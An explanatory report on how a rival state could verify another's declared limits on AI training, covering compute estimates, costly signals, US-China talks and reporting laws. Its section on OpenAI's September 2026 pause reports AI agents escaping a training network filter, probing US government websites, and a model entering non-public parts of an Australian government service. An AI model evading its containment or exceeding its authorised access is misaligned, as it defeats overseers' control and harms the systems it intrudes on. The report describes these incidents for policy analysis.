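# Checking whether a rival state's declared AI plans match what it does

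## What is declared, and what can be checked

Governments and AI companies regularly announce how they will develop advanced AI, and a rival government then has to decide how far to believe them. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party does what it declared or agreed to do. Suppose a government announces that, for the next year, no company on its soil will start a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A rival might be willing to hold its own companies to the same limit, but if it did and the announcement was false, it would fall behind.

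The limit in this example is realistic. Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ operations, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI computing. The group extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027, so the limit would bind almost only the leading developers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use a promise of nearly this form as one of three test cases in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and suggest that readers picture the governments of the United States and China checking each other.

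### Training runs and their traces

In this report, an AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training creates or changes a model by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the error and adjusting the weights. Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both use AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time (NVIDIA's H100 is a common one). Companies install these chips in data centres, buildings with enough power, cooling and network capacity to run thousands of them.

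*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a large training run as hundreds or thousands of chips working together on a single job for weeks or months over fast connections. Inference needs far less traffic between chips.

A small group in a rented office could not run all this equipment unnoticed, because it would have to buy the chips, power them and house them. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists. To estimate a cluster's peak power demand, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page on computing clusters multiplies the rated power of one chip by the number of chips, then by a factor for the other hardware (1.82 in its data) and by another for cooling and losses in the building. If each chip draws 700 watts, 15,000 of them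 need about 19 megawatts before cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that large AI data centres often have their own electrical substations or stand next to a power plant.

Baker and colleagues rate the main ingredients of AI development by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. They chose to account for computing because chips do fairly well on both measures. Training data and algorithms take up very little space, since anyone can copy them to another disk. Electricity has a large physical footprint but countless other uses, so a verifier who tried to account for all of it would have to examine many uses unrelated to AI. Skilled engineers fall somewhere in the middle on both measures.

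These traces show that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, but they reveal much less about what its chips compute. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language digest of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A satellite photograph of the roof therefore can't show whether a hall full of chips only serves customers, as its operator may claim.

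Shavit concedes that his scheme misses small-scale training, which people can often do on consumer hardware, and that people can copy a trained model's weights from disk to disk without anyone noticing. The size of a training run is also only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do.

### Counting operations

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give two ways to estimate the total. The one that matters most to an outsider starts from the hardware:

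**operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform under ideal conditions, and it depends on the number format the developer uses. Utilisation is the share of that peak a workload achieves. Real runs fall well short of 100% because chips wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes on AI models give 30 to 50% as typical for large runs.

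Here is the formula with round numbers. Baker and colleagues, in a cost estimate, take one H100 at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second; call it 2 × 10¹⁵. Suppose a company has 15,000 of these chips, achieves 40% utilisation and trains for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Then:

15,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶

In the example, the run comes out just above the limit, but this result depends heavily on utilisation, which is the factor an outsider finds hardest to observe. Over the same 100 days, the same chips would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% utilisation, which is within the limit, and about 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%, which is over it. A rival that knew the exact number of chips and the exact dates, but not the utilisation, could not tell whether the company had kept within the limit.

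The rival can assume 100% utilisation to calculate the most computation a site could do. About 1,600 of these chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a site with 500 of them could not break the limit by itself in that time. But Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may learn to spread one run over several smaller sites. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. At 40% utilisation, about 4,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in a year.

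The other method of Sevilla and colleagues starts from the model. For each training example, the forward pass takes about two operations per connection in the model, and they multiply this by three to include the backward pass that adjusts the weights. They then multiply by the number of examples and the number of passes through them to get the total. Outsiders usually lack these figures, but the developer has them. The two methods' totals describe the same run and should agree, so if the chips could have performed far more operations than the declared work required, the operator needs to explain the difference.

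### What kind of statement it is

The announcement in the example mixes several things that are easy to confuse. An intention is a state of mind, in this case the ministers' current aim to keep companies under the limit. A published plan is a document, such as a national AI strategy with budgets and dates, and a government can revise it without having lied. A legal commitment is a rule that binds somebody, for example a statute that fines companies for exceeding the limit. An activity is what the chips in a data centre are computing this week.

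A government's intentions, its laws and the AI activity in its country often differ. Ministers can be sincere while a company trains in secret, and a statute can go unenforced for years. A false announcement therefore need not be a lie, since a government that speaks for private companies may not know what they are doing. Only the activity itself uses chips and power, so physical measurements give direct evidence of it and almost none of intentions. If a government promises that no training run of a certain kind will start for a year, no measurement on the day of the announcement can confirm that. A verifier can at best establish each month that no such run has started so far.

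A declaration here means a statement by a state or developer to another party about what AI computing it has, uses or plans to use. The declaration in the example is unilateral. No other state has agreed to anything, and the government can withdraw it. A treaty binds states to one another, but it need not provide for checking. Baker and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks formal verification and has a notorious record of violations.

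A reporting regime is a law or agreement that requires declarations, whether or not anyone checks them. In the European Union, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks once a model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the law firm WilmerHale's note *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). This rule does not forbid the training run or ensure that the notice is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says explicitly that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

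A declaration can misstate something or leave something out. Suppose the government lists five data centres and describes the work in each. The list is correct if the five do the work described, and complete if it omits no other data centre that belongs on it and no work inside the five. Baker and colleagues built their scheme on this distinction, which they took from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' nuclear declarations. A covert project, meaning AI development that a party hides from the verifier, could be in an undeclared data centre or share a hall with declared work.

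### Who does the checking

The verifier is the party that checks, and the operator is the party that runs the data centre. Technical papers often use "prover" for a company or government that tries to show it is complying, whether or not it is.

A rival state can act as the verifier. It needs no permission to use its national technical means (its own satellites, signals intelligence and other tools for watching from outside), but it needs consent to inspect sites in person. States have sometimes given that consent. Shavit cites the START treaties on nuclear arms, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random because it wanted certainty about America's.

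An international body can also take the role. Shavit's model is the IAEA, partly because its inspectors face a similar problem. The same types of centrifuge can make uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how long they run and how they are arranged.

A domestic regulator has the easiest access, since it can demand records from a company and punish it for breaking the rules. But in the example, the regulator belongs to the government whose word is in doubt, so even sound findings may do little to persuade a rival unless the rival has a separate reason to trust the regulator or can see the evidence for itself.

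A firm that rents out chips could also do part of the verifier's work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies providing the computing would confirm the notification before giving access.

### How the research field grew

Research on how to do this for AI is young. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware firm that works in the field, dates its start to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report with authors from some 30 institutions, including OpenAI and Google. The report called for developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument could make more or less likely, and recommended that at least one laboratory measure the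 computing power behind a single project in great detail. Shavit's 2023 proposal extended the idea to states that might cheat. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, developers would keep a record of each run for inspectors to match against the snapshots, and chip-producing countries would track chips so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Much longer reports followed in 2024 and 2025. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, single out three as major works, including one by Scher and Thiergart and one by Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of verification, but warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. Hardware experiments aimed at operators who try to hide training came in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026),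 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe on the power supply of an NVIDIA H200 to tell training from inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to check whether an H200 was doing only its declared work. Each experiment monitored a single chip, whereas the 100-day run worked out above would occupy 15,000.

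## Why a statement of intent proves little by itself

Suppose that the rival in the running example has only the government's promise of a one-year limit to go on, and has not yet inspected or measured anything. Sceptics hold that the promise alone should leave the rival's opinion exactly where it was, and they argue as follows:

1. Intentions are private. Only the ministers know whether they mean to keep to the limit.
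2. A government that plans to break the limit gains by promising to keep it, because the rival may then hold back its own companies.
3. Honest and dishonest governments therefore make the same promise, and hearing it does not help the rival tell which kind it faces.
4. Even an honest government can change its mind, so a correct reading of its intentions today would not settle what it does in six months.

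Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They treat private diplomatic assurances as the standard example of cheap talk, which they find least adequate when the stakes are high. They still give it some weight, because officials who stress the same aims year after year give a rival some evidence, though noisy, of what they want.

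The argument also assumes that a state would gain by deceiving its rival, which is not true of every message. If two governments both fear that an AI agent could escape its operator and attack computers in both countries, neither has much reason to send the other a false warning. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because both sides wanted fewer accidents (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). A promise to limit training is much harder to trust, because the state making it could gain by lying.

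### Can one state know what another intends?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato extends this scepticism to actions. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour gives others a reliable basis for judging its intentions. On this view, a rival could know that a government is democratic and watch it keep a treaty for ten years, and still not know what it intends. Rosato takes this to support structural realism, the theory that great powers compete for security because no higher authority can protect them from each other.

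In his policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Sebastian Rosato argues that when governments cannot be confident of each other's peaceful intentions, they strengthen their forces and alliances. The other side reacts, and the result can be an arms race or a war. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, examines pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the Soviet Union and the United States from 1985 to 1990. He concludes that even these governments were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security as a result.

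Four scholars answered Rosato in the same journal a year later, in an exchange titled *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Kydd, one of the four, had already developed a theory of trust between states based on gestures that require so much sacrifice that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to make them.

Rosato's claim is about confidence in a rival's intentions, but governments often act on much less. A government deciding whether to hold back its companies for a year needs to know whether the risk of being cheated is small enough to accept. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a rival already unsure whether America could dominate it, or would want to, may need only a little more reassurance to refrain from preventive war. States can also reach agreements without trust. In 1987, during a period Rosato describes as acutely uncertain, Washington and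 Moscow signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors on each other's soil. If he is right about intentions, governments have even more reason to check what a rival does.

### How much a promise should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. In terms of odds:

**odds after = odds before × (chance that an honest state does this ÷ chance that a dishonest state does this)**

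The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often dishonest governments promise restraint. Suppose the rival thinks the government is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. If 90% of honest states and 90% of dishonest states would make the promise, the ratio of the two figures is 1, and the rival's estimate that the government is honest stays at 50%. The same would be true if both figures were 30%, because only their ratio matters.

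Now suppose 80% of honest states would perform some act, but only 20% of dishonest ones would. Out of 50 honest and 50 dishonest states, 40 honest and 10 dishonest ones would perform it. Seeing a state perform the act therefore raises the estimated chance that it is honest from 50% to 80%. If the state could have performed the act but didn't, the estimate falls to 20%.

The result depends heavily on the rival's starting estimate. A suspicious rival that began at 10% would reach only about 31% after seeing the same act. The act is also weaker evidence if dishonest states copy it. If they notice that it works and 60% of them start performing it, the rival that began at 50% should rise only to about 57%.

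This arithmetic leaves out the chance that a government will change its mind. If the rival is 80% sure that a government is honest today, but sees a one in four chance that an honest government will drop the policy within the year, its estimate that the promise will hold is only 60%. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. The standard models of signalling assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but officials leave office and those who remain may change their aims. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect American aims to grow more aggressive as the United States gets closer to dominance.

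### Signals that cost something

The rival therefore needs an act that honest governments perform much more often than dishonest ones. Scholars call this a costly signal, an act that a state would be less likely to take if its stated intention were false. James Fearon, a political scientist, distinguished two kinds in 1997. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss later if it goes back on its word, for instance by making a promise so publicly that breaking it would ruin its reputation. It sinks costs when it takes a loss now, whatever it does afterwards. Mobilising troops does some of both, since the money is spent at once and the army is then better placed to fight. Fearon was explaining threats, and Patell and Guest adapt his scheme to promises of restraint.

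*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea to AI using four categories. Examples of tying hands include unilateral policy statements and public commitments to test AI models. Sunk costs include licensing rules for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. Instalment costs fall due in the future, as with sustained verification or tools that account for the use of chips in data centres. Reducible costs are paid upfront, but the sender can recover them later through its own conduct, for example by investing in interpretable AI models.

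CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that carry a penalty for the sender if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands, where the penalty comes only if a government breaks its word, but it fits sunk costs poorly, because a government bears those even if it keeps its word. Whether a promise to limit training works as a signal depends on this difference.

Suppose an honest government gains 10 units from being believed, because its rival slows down. A dishonest government gains 30, because it also gets a secret lead. If a government must publicly destroy 8 units to be believed, both will do it. If it must destroy 15, only the dishonest one will. The dishonest government will therefore match any sacrifice the honest one is willing to make. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about a state on its way to overwhelming power through AI. An aggressive state has more to gain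 from keeping its rivals calm, so it will always copy a sunk cost.

A promise can be better evidence of intent when breaking it carries a penalty, an approach known as tying hands. Suppose the penalty is 40 units and a dishonest government would gain 30 by promising and then cheating. If cheating were always detected, that government would lose more than it gained, so it would rather not promise at all. An honest government would keep its promise and never face the penalty. But with an even chance of detection, the expected penalty is only 20, and cheating is worthwhile again. In this example, the rival has to detect more than three in four violations before the promise separates honest governments from dishonest ones. A public pledge is therefore a poor substitute for verification, since breaking it brings a penalty only when others can find out.

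### Which acts by an AI power would qualify

A public pledge may do little to constrain a state, even if others can reliably detect violations. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but a state that is far enough ahead may no longer care. These doubts are strongest in a race for dominance. A damaged reputation would matter more under a one-year limit between two powers that expect to keep trading and negotiating.

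Licensing rules and testing facilities are useful, but they provide almost no evidence of restraint, because a government that plans to cheat would also want to test its own models.

Admitting inspectors is a better signal. Honest and cheating governments both give up some secrecy when they let a rival's experts into a data centre, but only a government that is breaking the limit there also risks exposure, which meets the condition set out in the arithmetic above. That extra risk disappears if the inspectors can visit only buildings where nothing forbidden happens. A state with a covert project elsewhere could admit them to its five declared sites and lose little more than an honest state would.

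It matters a lot whether the government dismantles its chips or only switches them off. An idle cluster costs its owner money every day, but the owner can restart it. The 15,000 chips in the worked example could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations about 100 days after a restart. Destroying chips is permanent, and it helps the rival even if the government is lying about its motives, because the remaining chips have limited computing power. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an act that removes an option entirely. Dismantling chips comes close to that if the rival knows how many others exist and the government can't soon buy more.

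Patell and Guest also discuss escrow, in which a state hands over assets that it loses if it breaks its commitment and recovers if it honours it. They count such reducible costs among the more promising signals, though governments have hardly any experience with them. The parties would also have to agree on who decides whether the state has broken its commitment.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

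OpenAI's announcement of a training pause can serve as a real test case. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in one of the company's training runs, which was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS) reports that it then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

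OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* put the pause at 11 days, so OpenAI counted from 20 September. The public heard of the pause about six days before it ended, and for the 22 days after it ended, anyone relying on the announcement would have wrongly believed that training was still paused. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had not set a minimum length or undertaken to announce the restart, and its test for resuming was its own confidence.

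Suppose officials in Beijing had wanted to know on 25 September whether American frontier development was slowing down. After such an incident, a company would have announced a pause whether it meant to slow down, to close the gap and return to full speed, or mainly to calm Congress. Condon notes that lawmakers were pressing the laboratories to slow development. When OpenAI announced an earlier pause in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Because companies with such different motives would make the same announcement, the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

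The pause did have a downside for OpenAI because, as Axios observed, a cautious laboratory may release its models later than its competitors. But a company with no intention of slowing down could also accept losing 11 days, and the pause did not commit OpenAI to any later restraint. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes testing a signal's fakeability, meaning how hard it would be to send the signal successfully without performing the act behind it. A company can easily announce a pause without pausing, and outsiders would struggle to notice. OpenAI's September pause covered only its most capable models, and its *pacing our model development* states that its August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". If OpenAI switched the same chips to smaller models or customers' requests in September, the data centres may have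 drawn much the same power as before.

Beijing could have learned more about OpenAI's security from the company's admission that an agent had got past its controls. Companies rarely invent such failures, although a reputation for dangerously capable models can attract customers. OpenAI may have had a reason to speak first on the related incidents, since Transluce, an outside evaluator, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website.

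To confirm the pause itself, Beijing would have needed to know which data centres had been training the affected models and with how many chips. It would also have needed records of what those chips did before and after the stated date, some assurance that the work had not moved to rented chips elsewhere, and notice on the day training resumed from a source it had reason to believe. Even American evaluators with access to OpenAI had not checked everything. The Straits Times reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found vulnerabilities in the company's internal system in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

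### A company's intentions and its government's

The pause showed even less about the US government's intentions. Condon reports that President Trump told reporters that same weekend that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and meant to keep its lead over China. His statement was not binding either, but a government that secretly planned to slow down would gain little from telling its rival the opposite, except perhaps applause at home, so his refusal was better evidence of American policy than a promise of restraint would have been.

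CSET warns that private firms lead much of AI innovation and that their motives may differ from those of their home state. Observers abroad don't always distinguish a firm from its state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of DeepMind, the company that built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. That reading has some basis, since the US government has since made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. But it could lead Beijing to mistake one company's security fix for national policy, or to dismiss it as a government trick.

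Something close to the latter happened earlier that month. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. The essay also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the initiative an attempt to contain China, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "threat narratives". Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, reads the ministry's reply as a response to the framing and says it took no position on any particular way of slowing down. He expects Beijing to weigh both the safety benefits and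 the competitive effects of a proposal that would also preserve America's lead. Either a sincere advocate of safety or an advocate of American dominance could have written the essay, so Beijing could not tell from it which one it was dealing with.

Washington faces the same difficulty with Chinese companies. Zhao notes that a developer may postpone or scale back training when it cannot afford the computing costs, so a Chinese laboratory might pause only because it is short of money. Washington also cannot infer national policy from what individual experts say. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount". Gao's role is advisory, and the government can decide otherwise.

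A company's pause would be evidence about its government if the government had ordered it, applied the order to competing firms, and accepted some loss to enforce it. OpenAI's pause met none of these conditions. It was one firm's decision, and Axios reports that Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if Anthropic followed the safeguards in its own report.

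### Lies, broken promises and changed plans

Suppose the rival later discovers a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the country that had promised no such runs. The discovery shows that the promise was not kept, but not what the ministers intended.

| What happened | What the ministers intended when they spoke | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | To allow the run | Orders or budgets for the run that are older than the promise |
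| A broken promise | To keep the limit | A later decision to allow the run while the promise still stood |
| A changed plan | To keep the limit for as long as it suited them | A public withdrawal before the run began |
| A company acting without its government's knowledge | To keep the limit | Signs that the company hid the run from its own regulator |

Whether a change of course breaks a promise depends on the original wording. A government that promised to hold the limit for the full year breaks its word if it drops the limit early, even if it announces the change openly, while one that only published a plan does not. When OpenAI restarted, it neither broke a promise nor changed its plan, because it had said from the start that the pause would last until its own conditions were met.

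Measurements at the data centre cannot distinguish the four cases, but the dates of documents and the government's conduct once the rival confronts it can help. Ministers who did not know about the run have a reason to stop it, punish the company and open the site. Ministers who lied have a reason to delay, but they could also imitate an honest state by blaming and punishing the company. A government that says its own industry deceived it will be much more credible if it had already required companies to report such runs and can show what they filed.

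## What states and developers now have to report

No published agreement requires the United States or China to tell the other about planned, current or completed training runs. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. The duties that cover training itself come from domestic law and apply to companies.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

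American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was the only concrete understanding on AI that the two states had reached at the time of writing, and the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

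A second attempt began in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and the two presidents agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced both the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

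China has confirmed the outline. Its readout of the September talks mentioned continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing misuse, according to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). On 28 September its commerce ministry added that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent would lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, with a second to follow before the end of November (Global Times). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later gave the date of the second session as 27 November. Since both governments have announced the channel, neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

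Neither the United States nor China has said what it must report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The same article says that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. Had the model entered a Chinese ministry's server, the published terms would not settle whether Washington had to alert Beijing, how soon, or how much it had to disclose about the model. Washington would also have to learn of the incident from the company first, and Lim and Kok note that the plan does not yet involve private firms.

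Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not trust. Earlier hotlines have a less encouraging record. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Even a channel that both sides used faithfully would reveal little about training. A company could break a promised limit by training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and if no accident occurred, there would be nothing to report. If Beijing receives no alerts for a year, it cannot tell whether American laboratories had no serious incidents or Washington did not report them.

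The dialogue may cover more than the channel. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list this subject. From such an exchange, Beijing would learn how American laboratories test models in general, but not which model is in training or where.

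### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

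The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the official readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout does not mention military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

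The omission is only weak evidence that Beijing disputes Bessent's version. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that China's readout also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls. Even so, the omission leaves Washington with no Chinese text to cite if it later believes that China has broken the understanding.

Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Measuring chips and electricity would not help, because a data centre draws the same power whether or not an officer approves what the software recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure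 could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits are clear. An officer who approved each recommendation within seconds might still satisfy the understanding as Bessent described it.

### Notifying Brussels

Of the laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a declaration of training. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the limit in the running example. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will. The Act's preamble explains the second case by saying that developers allocate computing well in advance, so they can tell before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

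The 15,000 chips in the running example perform about 10²⁴ operations a day at 40% utilisation, so they would pass 10²⁵ on about the tenth day of their 100-day run. Even a company that waited until then would have to notify the Commission by about day 24, with three-quarters of the run left.

The notice must show that the model meets the condition. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the number of operations, the training time and the energy used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The developer must report serious incidents separately and without undue delay.

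Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's chapter on these models gives it no express power to enter a data centre and count the chips, so it would have to detect a false compute figure from the documents or the model.

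The duty applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever it is headquartered. An American or Chinese developer that sells in Europe therefore reports to an authority that neither the US nor the Chinese government controls. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it must also protect trade secrets, and the list would not give a rival the location of the chips or the dates of the training run. Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, so the US or Chinese government could in principle obtain the notices if the Commission agreed.

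The Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A company that never offers its model in Europe has nothing to notify either.

### The American rule on planned training

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023 and in force for a little over a year, required the Commerce Department to collect information on AI developers' plans as well as their past activity. Companies that were developing large general-purpose models, or showed an intent to do so, had to report "ongoing or planned" training, who held the model weights, how the companies protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. The interim threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

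In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, published a draft rule to make this a regular duty:

1. A company would notify the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months.
2. It would do the same for any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second.
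3. The bureau would then send questions about the company's activities, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

The running example would have crossed only one of the two thresholds. At the earlier figure of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, a cluster needs more than 50,000 chips to cross the cluster threshold, so the company would not have had to report its 15,000-chip cluster. Its 100-day run would have just crossed the training threshold. If the company had expected 30% utilisation instead of 40%, its forecast would have been below that threshold, and it could honestly have reported nothing in advance. If the run had then gone well enough to cross the threshold, the company would have had to report it only afterwards.

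Advance reports help anyone who later checks them, because a company must state the size and date of a training run before it can see what inspections or satellite images show. If it reported only afterwards, it could adjust those details to fit what others already knew. But advance reports also become wrong for innocent reasons, because companies postpone, resize and abandon runs. A regulator would need updates to tell a changed plan from a false one.

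The draft rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets officials demand records and inspect premises. The draft did not set up an inspection programme, so the bureau would mainly have read answers and asked for clarification.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the draft never became a final rule. In November 2026 his administration was considering making US companies report their use of Chinese AI models (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*). Washington would then know which Chinese models American firms use, but not how either country trains its models.

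### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

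Such a company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Unusually, this duty covers models that the public has never seen. But a company can summarise a model's risks without stating how many chips trained it, where or for how long, so the office may not learn what it would need to verify a limit on training.

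The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California might therefore receive no report of an AI agent that broke into a foreign government's server without hurting anyone. Any report would go to a state office in Sacramento, and the US federal government would have to alert the Chinese government.

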